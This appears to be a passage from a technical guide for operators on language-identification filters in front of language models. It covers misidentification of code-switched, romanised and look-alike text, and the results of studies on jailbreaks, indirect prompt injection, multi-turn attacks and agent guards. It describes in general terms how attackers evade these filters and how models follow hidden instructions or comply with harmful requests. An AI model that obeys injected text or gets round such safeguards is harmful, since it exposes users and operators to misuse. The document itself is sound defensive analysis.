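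Ordinary traffic also contains few attacks, so an operator can learn much more from it about false blocks than about the harm from wrong passes. The operator should add test prompts in unsupported languages, including those in which its model performed worst. Otherwise a threshold could look safe only because nobody attacked during the weeks sampled.

### When to review the list

The operator should review the list whenever one of the three sets changes. Customers' needs change when the shop enters a new market, and flagged prompts can reveal demand for a language the shop doesn't support.

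Vendors' coverage can change quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages* (2024) announced support for Spanish and French in December 2024. Six months later, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) put coverage at up to 60 languages for the new Standard tier. By mid-2026, the prompt-attack list had reached 84 entries. Before changing the list, an operator should check the current page for its own tier and type of check, and record the date.

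A new language identifier requires a new threshold, even if the language list stays the same. Fedorova and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 slightly improved OpenLID-v3's results on general benchmarks, while GlotLID did slightly better with no threshold.

An operator that changes models needs to test refusals again in every language on the list. If the South African shop's next model often answers harmful requests in Afrikaans, the shop should take Afrikaans off the list until it has another way to protect those conversations, even though customers still need the language and the classifier still covers it.

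## When does the filter misread the language?

Even with a well-chosen list and threshold, the filter can make the wrong decision if the identifier mislabels a text. A wrong label changes the decision only if either the text's actual language or the detected language is on the list, but not both. For example, an English-only filter blocks a Zulu prompt whether it is labelled Zulu or Xhosa, but lets it through if it is labelled English.

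### Languages without a label

A closed-set identifier gives a language it has no label for the label of a related language, or of another language in the same script. For example, Fedorova and colleagues found that OpenLID-v2, the predecessor of their own identifier, labelled 31% of the Occitan texts in the UDHR collection as Ligurian. Four of the seven translations filed under Occitan were in Francoprovençal, a neighbouring language for which OpenLID-v2 had no label.

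An identifier can also mislabel a language if it covers only one of that language's scripts. OpenLID-v2 had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic letters but not in Latin ones, so it labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian. In HPLT 3.0, a large web collection sorted with OpenLID-v2, half of the text labelled Bosnian was Serbian.

*DIVERS-Bench* found an even larger effect of missing labels than the CLD3 test described earlier. LangDetect, which supports few languages, averaged an F1 of 0.42 when the test included every language and 0.91 when it included only supported ones. Some of this gain probably comes from easier texts, since small identifiers tend to cover the best-documented languages.

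Adding labels to the identifier could reduce these errors, but each label needs training text and is another possible wrong answer when a text is short or unusual. Raising the threshold is simpler, but many wrong labels have high scores, as the CLD3 test also showed.

### Close relatives and short messages

Related languages share many words and spellings, so a classifier needs more text to tell them apart. *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017) tested strings of about 15 characters. Its classifier chose the right language family 99.2% of the time but the right language only 93.0% of the time.

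Most of these mistakes would have little effect on a shop that supports English and Afrikaans, the two Germanic languages in that test. A shop that supports Zulu but not Xhosa would have more trouble, because both belong to the Nguni family. If the model and the safety classifier handle both Zulu and Xhosa well, the simplest remedy is to allow both.

Better training can't remove all of these errors. Fedorova and colleagues examined mislabelled sentences from parliamentary debates in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian. They found that about 20% of these sentences contained nothing that clearly separated the three languages, and thought that even a native speaker would struggle to identify the language. Other errors came from the names of people and countries, or from older speakers' use of words that have dropped out of standard Croatian.

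An operator can run two language identifiers and accept a label only when they agree. On texts in Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three regional languages of Italy, this raised precision from 97.6% with GlotLID alone to 98.5%. Recall fell from 75% to 69%, and the rule discarded 45% of the Venetian texts. A filter that blocks any prompt without an accepted label would wrongly block every prompt in a supported language on which the identifiers disagreed.

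Identifiers can also confuse unrelated languages when a message is very short. According to *Language Detection For Short Text Messages In Social Media* (2016), Google designed CLD2, the predecessor of CLD3, for web pages of at least 200 characters. Fedorova and colleagues traced many errors in short Norwegian texts to personal names, dates and foreign words. A filter could therefore misread a customer's reply to a chatbot if it contains only a name and a delivery date.

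*Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) notes that the language of a one-word answer depends on the question. It also warns developers that identifiers can be weak on short English messages in particular. A chatbot has a record of its own questions, so the filter could assume that a very short reply is in the language of the conversation so far.

Another option is to label the reply together with the customer's earlier messages, which gives the identifier more text. But if the customer has written ten messages in English and then switches to Portuguese, the identifier will probably label the combined text as English.

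### Two languages in one message

Code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one text, is common among multilingual people. Kargaran and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.5% of tweets contain it. A language identifier that averages over the whole text usually reports only the dominant language.

The fastText formula explains why. Let $f$ be the share of a message's features that come from its English part, with the rest from a Portuguese part. Let $d_{en}$ be the average lead of English over Portuguese within the English part, and $d_{pt}$ the average lead of Portuguese within the Portuguese part. The lead of English in the whole message is then

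$$z_{en} - z_{pt} = f\,d_{en} - (1-f)\,d_{pt}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that English leads Portuguese by 10 on purely English text, Portuguese leads by 10 on purely Portuguese text, and a fifth of the message is in Portuguese. English then leads by $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$. If these are the only two candidates, softmax converts that lead into a confidence score of 0.998 for English. With 40% of the message in Portuguese, English still scores 0.88. A high score for English therefore doesn't mean that nearly all of the text is in English, and raising the threshold won't reliably detect text in other languages.

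Checking the identifier's second-ranked language doesn't help much with mixed-language text either. *DIVERS-Bench* collected sentences that mix two languages and measured how often an identifier's top two labels were the right pair. The best result for any pair was 16%, by OpenLID on Basque and Spanish. On English and Hindi, every identifier scored below 0.5%.

When a prompt mixes two languages, the detector's second-ranked label is often a language related to the first rather than the other language in the prompt. Kargaran and colleagues give the example of a Turkish sentence that ends with seven words of English. OpenLID ranked Turkish first, followed by North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar, Turkmen and Albanian, and it ranked English fifteenth.

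Their remedy, MaskLID, removes the words that point to the dominant language and then runs the same identifier again:

1. The identifier labels the whole sentence. In the example, the label is Turkish.
2. MaskLID scores each word separately against every language, and removes the word if Turkish is among its three best matches.
3. If more than 20 bytes remain, which is about 20 unaccented Latin letters, the identifier labels what is left.
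4. The process stops after a set number of rounds, normally two or three.

To limit mistakes, MaskLID also gathers the words for which the language is among the 15 best matches. It accepts the label only if those words alone score highly for that language (at least 0.9 in the tests). After MaskLID removed the Turkish words from the example, OpenLID labelled the remainder as English with a score of 0.9999.

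The table shows how often GlotLID gave exactly the right set of languages with and without MaskLID.

| Languages in the sentence | Sentences | GlotLID alone | With MaskLID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turkish and English | 333 | 4 | 91 |
| Basque and Spanish | 440 | 9 | 43 |
| Hindi and English | 253 | 5 | 29 |
| Nepali and English | 712 | 0 | 22 |
| English only | 508 | 486 | 459 |

MaskLID is a clear improvement, but it still missed 73% of the Turkish-English mixtures and 97% of the Nepali-English ones. With these settings, it can't detect a lone borrowed word. It also requires each word's contribution to each language's score, which fastText provides directly but a transformer such as the one in LLM Guard doesn't.

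In the last row, GlotLID alone wrongly detected a second language in 4 of the 508 English sentences, and GlotLID with MaskLID did so in 31, or 6%. An English-only filter that used MaskLID and blocked any prompt with a second language would block all 31. Raising the minimum remainder from 20 to 25 bytes increased the number of correctly labelled English sentences from 459 to 473, but reduced the number of correctly labelled sentences mixing Turkish and English from 91 to 67.

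Sentence matching, described earlier, is simpler, but each label is based on less text. UniLID is 95.1% accurate on texts of 30 to 75 characters. If its errors are independent, a message of five sentences of that length would have about a 22% chance of at least one wrong label. Sentence matching also does little to handle a language switch in the middle of a sentence, the kind *DIVERS-Bench* tested. An operator can ignore very short fragments, as CrowdStrike's primary and secondary settings allow, but then a short passage in a blocked language can get through the filter.

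When a prompt mixes scripts, a filter could separate them before any other check, since doing so takes little computation. Kargaran and colleagues left mixed Chinese and English out of their tests because software can separate the two scripts perfectly and send each part to the identifier. Without that step, the identifiers in *DIVERS-Bench* found both languages in fewer than 0.4% of sentences that mixed Chinese and English. Separating scripts won't help when both languages use Latin letters.

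### Hindi in Latin letters

People often type languages that have non-Latin scripts in Latin letters, especially in text messages and on social media. In this romanised text, the language identifier can no longer use the original script, its easiest clue. Hindi and Urdu, for example, normally use different scripts, but in Latin letters they share many words and the same variant spellings.

Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023), in *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, built a test for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution. The best identifiers were right nearly 99% of the time in the native scripts. On romanised text, which covered 20 of the languages, the best reached 80.4% and a fastText model reached 71.5%. Madhani and colleagues say the main difficulties are the similarity of the languages and a lack of training text.

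The shortage of romanised text can perpetuate itself. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* explains that developers who collect web text often discard pages with low language scores. Romanised pages tend to score low, so the collections contain little romanised text for training the next identifier.

The same paper shows that better artificial training text can recover much of the lost accuracy. Earlier developers had made such text with software that converted native-script sentences into Latin letters and always spelled a given word the same way. Real writers spell the same word differently, so one Hindi word for "complete" appears as *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn*. The new method picks at random from the eight most likely spellings of each word, favouring the likelier ones.

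fastText reached 80.7% accuracy on the romanised test when trained on the old text, 90.5% when trained on the old and new text together, and 92.2% with romanised sentences from the web added. A much larger transformer trained on the same material reached 91.8%, so the improvement doesn't require a slower identifier.

The method requires word lists that record how people actually spell. The best results came from lists with 265,000 words in 11 languages and an average of 2.8 spellings per word. Lists with 18 million words, but barely more than one spelling for each, produced a less accurate identifier. An operator can expect a smaller gain for languages without good lists.

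Some languages remain hard to identify. On a separate set of human-written sentences, the share of romanised Urdu labelled correctly rose from 43% to only 65%. A filter that allows Hindi and blocks Urdu would often make the wrong decision on such text.

These figures also don't show how often an identifier confuses romanised Hindi with English, the mistake that matters most to an English-only filter, because every test sentence was in an Indian language. The operator needs to test for that separately, using messages that people have typed, because Madhani and colleagues' best identifier scored 96.0% when software had romanised the test sentences but only 80.4% when people had.

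### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode gives separate numbers to characters that look the same, such as the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о". A reader may not notice if one replaces the other, but a language identifier then processes different character sequences. Replacing only the "c" in "parcel" with its Cyrillic lookalike changes three of the word's four three-character sequences.

A random-replacement test by Meister and colleagues gives a rough idea of how look-alike characters affect accuracy. With half of the characters replaced, accuracy fell from about 95% to 63% for fastText and from 96% to 47% for UniLID. Look-alikes might have a different effect, because random replacements can come from any script. The same share of changes would probably reduce accuracy more on short messages.

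Unicode normalisation is one remedy, which converts different encodings of equivalent characters into a standard form. The most thorough version, for example, turns the wide Latin letters used in some East Asian text into ordinary ones. It can also change meaning, as when "10²" becomes "102". An operator can avoid this by normalising a copy of the prompt for the filter and the safety classifier, and sending the original to the model.

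Normalisation doesn't turn a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, because Unicode treats them as different letters, so the filter needs another check for words that mix scripts. CrowdStrike includes one in a detector for characters that can disguise prompt injection. The detector also looks for invisible characters and for letters with three or more stacked accents or other marks.

Each check can flag harmless text. Russian speakers sometimes add a Cyrillic ending to a brand name in Latin letters, and ordinary Japanese words combine Chinese characters with Japanese ones. Persian uses an invisible character to control how letters join, so deleting all invisible characters would damage normal Persian spelling. CrowdStrike lets operators exclude particular characters for such reasons. Protect AI had to correct its invisible-text scanner to accept line breaks and tabs. Flagging these characters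 for further checks is therefore safer than blocking every message that contains them.

### Code and encoded text

Some text has no correct language label. A customer might paste in an error message, a tracking link or a few lines of program code. Someone might also encode a sentence, converting it into a notation meant for computers to store or transmit text. A language model may be able to recover the original sentence, but its language is hard to detect from the encoded characters.

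If the identifier spreads its scores over many languages, the text is unclassified, and the operator must have a rule for whether to block it. Allowing unclassified text lets an encoded sentence through, while blocking it also blocks a customer's tracking link. The rule doesn't apply if the identifier gives the text a high score for one language. Code, for example, could easily be classified as English because programming languages borrow many English words.

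OpenLID-v3's "not-a-language" label avoids some of these accidents. Fedorova and colleagues trained it on material that GlotLID's developers had already marked as non-language or undetermined. But OpenLID-v3 also gave this label to real language, most often long, colloquial run-on sentences with little punctuation. Many chat messages are written this way. They tested the identifier on web pages, tweets and parliamentary speech, so an operator worried about deliberate encodings would have to test those separately.

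Some products detect code directly. F5's language identifier can search for known code patterns, but the option is off in the sample configuration. CrowdStrike has a separate code detector with its own threshold. These tools let an operator treat code differently from other unclassified text. For example, a software company might send code to the safety classifier, while a parcel shop could ask the customer to describe the problem in words.

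### Text beyond the input window

XLM-RoBERTa, the model behind LLM Guard's Language Scanner, has an input window of 512 tokens, so it can process only a few hundred English words at once. The language model being protected usually has a far larger window, so it can process text that XLM-RoBERTa never receives.

The usage example for Protect AI's scanner selects whole-text matching. Until a test on the installed version shows otherwise, an operator using this setting should assume that the scanner doesn't check the end of a long prompt, given the truncation fix mentioned earlier. The test can use harmless text.

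A token limit also covers different amounts of text in different scripts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) found that a tokenizer designed for Indian languages needed 1.84 times as many tokens per word for romanised text as for native script. For Tamil, it needed 6.0 tokens per word in romanised text and 2.3 in native script. At those rates, a 512-token window would hold about 221 words of Tamil in native script but only 86 in romanised form. The language identifier's tokenizer would give different numbers, and the romanised samples were converted mechanically, but the limit could still cut off romanised messages much earlier.

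The filter can divide a long prompt into pieces and label each one, as F5's does. A 10,000-token document would need 20 windows of 512 tokens. The check would take about 0.6 seconds at 31 milliseconds per window, the typical time in Protect AI's benchmark on a server without a GPU. Labelling more pieces also creates more chances for a mistake. A shop whose customers write short questions could avoid both problems by refusing prompts longer than one window.

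fastText has no such limit, because it can average any number of features. On a long document, however, the averaging itself can hide a foreign paragraph near the end.

### Why the model can read what the identifier can't

These errors all arise because the identifier and the language model process the same text for different purposes. The identifier reduces a message to scores for a fixed set of labels. Its developers usually train it on examples that are each in one language, and fastText largely ignores word order. The language model can answer without naming the language. It learns from a much wider mixture of text, including code and informal writing, and uses the surrounding words to work out what an unusual spelling means.

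The model won't always be able to interpret text that the identifier misses, because romanised text is also scarce in many of the collections used to train language models. GlotCC, a web collection sorted with GlotLID, contains about 32,000 romanised sentences in Hindi but only 30 in Sindhi. A model may therefore handle romanised Hindi well and romanised Sindhi poorly. The filter's errors matter most for ways of writing that are common enough for the model to have learned but missing from the identifier's training text.

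An operator can look for these cases by collecting harmless questions in unsupported languages, including some that are romanised or mix languages, and sending each to both the filter and the model. If the filter passes a question as English and the model answers it correctly, a harmful request written the same way would probably reach the model in a form it can understand.

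## What gets through when the language is read correctly?

An English-only filter with a perfect language identifier would block every prompt in Zulu and pass every prompt in English, including jailbreaks and requests for an answer in Zulu. It would also do nothing about text that reaches the model by another route, such as a web page or a voice recording.

### Jailbreaks in a supported language

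Jailbreaks in supported languages are probably the largest of these gaps. Any attacker who writes English can use one, and some models are more vulnerable in English than in other languages. The filter passes these prompts by design, so the safety classifier and the model have to stop them.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared guardrails with general language models instructed to do the same job. The table gives average results over four collections of jailbreaks.

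| System | Attacks detected (%) | Harmless prompts flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3 | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3 | 9.7 |

Many of the harmless prompts were innocent requests written in the form of a jailbreak, so Lakera Guard would probably flag far fewer of a shop's everyday messages. Still, its results suggest that it reacts more to the form of a prompt than to what the prompt asks for. The best classifiers do well when no jailbreak is added. Under that condition, Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The rates in the table aren't for English alone, because about a tenth of the prompts in one of the four collections were translations into low-resource languages.

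A guardrail that does well on public jailbreaks may do worse on new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models. Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its score fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 prompts created for the study. Young suspects that developers had trained their guardrails on the public prompts. The new prompts were also of different kinds, so some of the drop may be because they were harder.

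Checking the model's answer as well as the prompt catches some of what the prompt check misses. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama Guard flagged 56% of the prompts in one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, and that only 20% escaped both checks. The benefit can be much smaller. In *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), checking the answers of a different model raised Llama Guard 4's detection rate only from 68% to 72%.

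Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack technique they tried could be detected by at least one filter. That is less reassuring for an operator who runs only one. One attack on Llama 2 got past OpenAI's moderation service 57% of the time, Llama Guard 35% and a third filter 2%.

What gets through also depends on the model. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tried 500 expert-designed jailbreaks on four leading models (*AI Security Leaderboard*). They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous subject, such as chemical weapons. They found 385 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

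Changing the list of allowed languages can't close this gap, because English has to stay on it. Adding another safeguard may not help either. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a guard model cut the success rate of one kind of attack from 74% to 3%, but five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference, so an operator has to measure what each safeguard stops.

### Answers in another language

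A customer can write in English and ask for the answer in Portuguese. The prompt filter passes the request, and the model's answer then goes to a safety classifier that may cover Portuguese poorly. A harmful answer that the classifier would have caught in English could get through.

LLM Guard has two checks on the answer's language. One compares the language with an allowed list, as the prompt filter does, and Protect AI documents that this check also fails open. The other, *LanguageSame Scanner*, checks only that the prompt and the answer are in the same language. The table shows how both checks would treat four exchanges if the shop allowed only English.

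| Prompt | Answer | English-only list for prompts and answers | Same-language check |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | pass | pass |
| English | Portuguese | answer fails | fail |
| Portuguese | English | prompt fails | fail |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | prompt fails | pass |

The last row shows why the same-language check can't replace a list of supported languages. Protect AI presents the check mainly as a way to keep output consistent, and a conversation held entirely in an unsupported language passes it.

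Both checks block some legitimate requests. A customer might ask how to write "please leave it with my neighbour" in Portuguese for a note to the courier. The correct answer is in Portuguese, so it fails both the English-only list and the same-language check. If the shop adds Portuguese to its list, the answer still fails the same-language check. Language teachers and people writing to foreign suppliers would have the same trouble.

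The same-language check also takes longer than the list check because it labels two texts. In Protect AI's benchmark on an Azure server with ONNX, it averaged 79 milliseconds on very short text, compared with 28 for the list check.

A wider language filter helps with this gap. An operator whose assistant never needs to translate can also limit answers to the languages allowed in prompts, which keeps them in languages the classifier covers. An operator who offers translation needs a classifier that works in every language the assistant may write.

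### Documents, images, speech and earlier messages

A language model receives more than the latest prompt. Timm and colleagues list other inputs that an attack can use, including earlier messages, tool descriptions and tool results. They note that models sometimes give tool results more authority than the user's words.

Suppose the shop's assistant opens a supplier's web page to answer a question, and someone has hidden instructions in the page. The model may follow them as if the customer or the shop had written them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) explains that applications often place outside material next to instructions, so the model can treat data as an instruction.

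A filter that checks only prompts misses instructions hidden in other text the model reads, such as a page. In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested a detector that checks such text, using emails, tables and other texts in English and Bangla with hidden instructions. When the detector flagged a text, the system warned the model and let it continue. Averaged over seven models, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 21% in English and from 26% to 20% in Bangla.

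Without the detector, the attacks worked less often in Bangla than in English, possibly because the Bangla versions were machine translations. Rejecting every Bangla document would have left the more successful English attacks in place.

A shop whose documents are all in English can still run its language filter on retrieved text, preferably in small pieces. Filtering this way would be impractical for an assistant that searches the web or reads customers' email. Either way, English injections need a separate detector. The best detectors look promising. On two public collections of injection attempts, Waibl and colleagues found that PIGuard detected 92.1% and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts.

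Text in a screenshot reaches the model as an image, so a language filter has no text to label. An operator can extract the words first and send them through the same checks as a typed prompt, but an English jailbreak would still pass the language filter, just as it does when typed.

Speech raises a similar problem. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) turned 100 harmful requests into synthetic speech in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and in all ten pairings of those languages. It tested nine models on the recordings. Eight of them process audio directly, so there is no separate transcript for a text filter to check. A language model judged the answers.

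On average, the models complied with 16.4% of requests in a single language, 17.0% of those that mixed English with another language, and 20.9% of those that mixed two languages other than English. One model showed the opposite pattern. The averages for individual models ranged from 5% to 48%, so the choice of model mattered far more than the mix of languages.

To filter speech by language, an operator would have to transcribe it first or use a language identifier built for audio. That might remove the mixed recordings, which were the most successful, but spoken English would still pass. A safety classifier could check the transcript, and a check on the model's answer would work however the request arrived.

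A filter that labels only the newest message does not check the language of earlier ones. In some applications, the user's device sends the conversation history with each new message, so an attacker can invent earlier turns in any language. The operator can run the filter on the whole history or, better, keep the history on its own server.

The other problem is a harmful request spread over several messages, each harmless enough to pass. A perfect English-only filter would allow every such conversation in English, the language in which Marx and Dunaiski's replayed conversations worked best.

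Many safety classifiers do little better against these conversations. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), three guardrails let through 98.5% to 99.8% of the conversations in one set of multi-turn attacks. Llama Guard reduced the attacks' success rate only from 16.3% to 16.2%. *SafeDream* (2026) attributes this kind of weakness to evaluating each turn separately, so that guardrails can detect an attack only after harmful content has appeared. The operator needs a classifier that evaluates the whole conversation.

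### When an agent's guard depends on the user's language

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending an email or making a bank transfer. Some operators use another model, called a guard, to check each action before the agent takes it. The guard receives the user's request, a record of the agent's actions so far and the proposed tool call, then allows or blocks the call.

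Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested whether the language of a request affects a guard's verdict on a proposed action. They took 1,220 proposed actions, 352 of them unsafe, from tasks based on 58 user requests. They translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else identical, including the tool call and the record. Translation therefore couldn't change whether an action was safe, so a consistent guard would give the same verdict in every language.

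They tested 19 guards, most of them general language models instructed to act as guards. The four released models trained specifically to judge agents were the most sensitive to language. The table shows the percentage of their verdicts that changed with the language, minus the percentage that changed when only the spaces in the English request were altered.

| Guard | Reworded in English | German and French | Turkish | Swahili and Amharic |
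|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ShieldAgent | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 10.4 |
| AgentDoG | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 6.9 |
| TS-Guard | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Safiron | 1.3 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 |

Changing the language can improve verdicts as well as worsen them. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of safe actions in English and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in the other languages, with no clear drop in the attacks it caught. TS-Guard blocked more safe actions in German, Turkish and Amharic than in English, but fewer in Swahili. Safiron caught about 3 percentage points fewer attacks in Turkish, Swahili and Amharic than in English.

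Among the general models, those with 12 to 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) tended to block more safe actions after translation, while some smaller ones missed more attacks. Nemotron Nano 9B lost the most, 7.4 points in Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in German, French or Turkish, the three languages it was tested in. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no significant change in any of the five languages. It also gave the same verdicts on the original English tasks when the researchers removed the request, so those verdicts evidently depended on the record alone.

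The changes were concentrated in a few requests. In one task about a Paris hotel, TS-Guard blocked 12% of the actions when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. A Turkish speaker making that request would find the agent almost unusable, although the average change for Turkish is under 5 points.

One possible cause is a mismatch between the request and the record. In about 60% of the steps, the record restated the original English request. Some guards changed more verdicts in those steps, perhaps because the two versions no longer matched. Others changed more verdicts in the remaining steps, perhaps because they treated the foreign language itself as a sign of risk. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They also warn that, with only 58 requests, their margins of error are probably too narrow.

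Running the language filter again at every step of an agent's work would add little. The user's request is the same at step 20 as at step 1, so its language only needs to be checked once, when it arrives. The other text in the agent's record doesn't reliably show the user's language, because a Turkish user's agent may read English web pages and call tools with English names. A filter that required the text at each step to match the user's language would flag much of this normal work.

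The gain from blocking prompts in unsupported languages before they reach the guard can be small compared with the guard's other errors. An English-only filter would avoid Nemotron Nano 9B's 7.4-point loss in Amharic, but the guard would still miss 46% of attacks in English.

If the operator supports Turkish, the filter passes the request and the guard has to handle it. The operator should therefore consider the guard as well as the safety classifier when deciding which languages to support, and should test the guard on the same actions in each language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recommend including long requests with several tasks, where many of the largest changes occurred. Translating the request into English for the guard might also help, but they didn't test it.

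## Who is wrongly blocked, and can an attacker trigger blocks?

A language filter blocks two groups of harmless people. Some write in a supported language that the identifier mislabels as unsupported, so the filter blocks them by mistake. Others write in an unsupported language, which the operator intended to block.

Suppose a shop receives 9,600 prompts in supported languages and 400 in unsupported ones. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the first group and catches all of the second, it blocks 496 prompts. If one in 200 of the unsupported prompts is an attack, only two of those blocks stop an attack. Another 96 are prompts whose language was misidentified, and 398 are from harmless people who wrote in an unsupported language. These figures are invented, but they show that a better language identifier would reduce only the 96 mistaken blocks, since the filter would still block the other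 398 harmless prompts.

### Short messages in African American English

The most direct evidence on which groups are wrongly blocked is nearly ten years old. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) tested whether language identifiers recognise African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, as English. Their earlier study with Lisa Green, *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016), found a racial disparity, but in a sample of only 200 tweets.

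In the new study, Blodgett and O'Connor used 20,000 tweets sent in the United States in 2013. A statistical model linked the words in tweets to census figures for the areas the tweets came from. The researchers kept tweets whose language the model associated strongly with either African-American or white populations, so the groups reflect the language of the tweets, not the known race of their writers. For each group, they sampled 2,500 tweets in each of four length ranges. The table gives the percentage of tweets in the two shortest ranges that each identifier labelled as English.

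| Identifier | African-American-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | African-American-aligned, 6–10 words | White-aligned, 6–10 words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| langid.py | 68.0 | 70.8 | 84.6 | 91.6 |
| IBM Watson | 62.8 | 77.9 | 91.9 | 95.7 |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6 | 94.2 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Twitter | 54.0 | 73.7 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

Nearly all the tweets checked by hand were in English, so almost every non-English label was a mistake. An English-only filter that used Twitter's labels would have blocked 46% of the shortest African-American-aligned tweets and 26% of the shortest white-aligned ones. The gaps between the two groups for the shortest tweets range from 2.8 to 19.7 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the lower end as 6.6.

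On tweets longer than ten words, every language identifier labelled at least 93% of each group correctly. But 42% of the African-American-aligned tweets in the full collection had five words or fewer, about the length of a quick reply to a chatbot.

Raising the threshold wouldn't have prevented all these mistakes. One tweet read "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!", where "den" is "then" and "finna" means "about to". langid.py labelled it Danish with more than 99.9% confidence, so even a filter that lets prompts through when the detector is unsure would have blocked it.

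Newer studies have mixed results. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 filters that developers use to select training text. Thirteen, including fastText's English identifier, gave lower scores to web pages associated with African American English than to pages associated with white mainstream English. The scores are standardised, so they don't show how many pages would fall below a given threshold.

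The pages may also be poor examples of the dialect. Deas and colleagues selected pages that a classifier had given a probability of at least 0.8. Native speakers checked pages from another collection that the same classifier had scored, and found features of the dialect in only 31% of those scored 0.8 to 0.9 and 23% of those scored higher. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names.

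*Dolma* (2024), a paper about an open collection of training text, reports more reassuring results. Its developers tested fastText on spoken and written English from nine countries. At a threshold of 0.5 it recognised every document as English, and at 0.9 most still passed. But these were whole documents, and neither newer study separately tested messages of a few words, where the 2017 gaps were usually widest. An operator with an English-only filter should test its own identifier on messages that short.

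### Names, creoles and mixed languages

Standard English can also score low if it contains many names. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to infer where many of the sites came from. Four language identifiers gave lower English scores to pages from Asia, even after the researchers allowed for topic and length. Some of these pages were multilingual, but others were in English and contained names of people, products and places that the identifiers associated with other languages. The study had already excluded pages that fastText scored at 0.5 or below, so it may have missed the worst cases.

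A language filter may wrongly block a customer who asks in English about a parcel for someone in Hai Phong, because the prompt may contain more letters in Vietnamese names than in English words. Programmers who paste in code and students who ask about a foreign quotation face a similar risk. Operators can reduce this risk by removing recognised names, order numbers and code before identifying the language, while still running the safety classifier on the full prompt.

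A filter can wrongly block speakers of a smaller language by mistaking it for a larger relative. In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) collected short sentences that are correct in two closely related languages. The language detector GlotLID labelled 97% of the sentences shared by Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese, and 2% as Galician. A shop in Galicia that used it and accepted Galician and Spanish but not Portuguese would block nearly all of them. Detectors don't always pick the larger language, though. fastText labelled 62% of the sentences shared by Czech and Slovak as Slovak, the smaller of the two, while OpenLID labelled 91% as Czech.

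The same study converted Russian, Ukrainian, Serbian, Bulgarian and Macedonian text into Latin letters. fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored an F1 of zero on the converted text. A shop that supports Russian may therefore block Russian customers who type in Latin letters. Leaving out accents lowered scores less, and most identifiers kept an F1 above 0.80 on unaccented Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese.

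For creoles, it is unclear which blocks are mistakes. About 15 million people speak French-based creoles, according to *KréyoLID* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2025). These languages share much of their vocabulary with French, and their spelling varies. An identifier may label one message in Réunion Creole as French and another as something else, so a French-only filter could accept one message from a customer and block the next. Training text is also scarce. GlotCC, the web collection described earlier, contained only 49 pages in Réunion Creole, although the language has an active online community.

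*Language ID in the Wild* (2020) gives examples of formal sentences that are identical in Nigerian Pidgin and English, and of informal Pidgin sentences that are not, such as "abeg, you fit help me?" An English-only filter might pass a customer's formal complaint and then block their informal request for help.

*DIVERS-Bench* found that language identifiers often label mixed-language text as English. An English-only filter that assigns one language to each message would therefore pass many messages from people who mix languages. It would block more of them if it checked each sentence or looked for a second language.

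Better training can reduce the harm from searching for a second language. Radoła and colleagues combined MaskLID with an identifier they had trained on single words as well as sentences. Compared with MaskLID and GlotLID together, this raised the score on text in one language from 0.69 to 0.96 and on mixed text from 0.31 to 0.39, so most of the gain went to people who hadn't mixed languages.

Measured false-block rates will differ between groups by chance, even if the filter treats them all equally. In simulations from *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* with ten groups, 100 test cases each and a true error rate of 10% in every group, the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 9.2 percentage points. An operator would need about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group with an error rate of 20%, and about 800 if that group's rate were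 15%.

### Is it fair to block a whole language?

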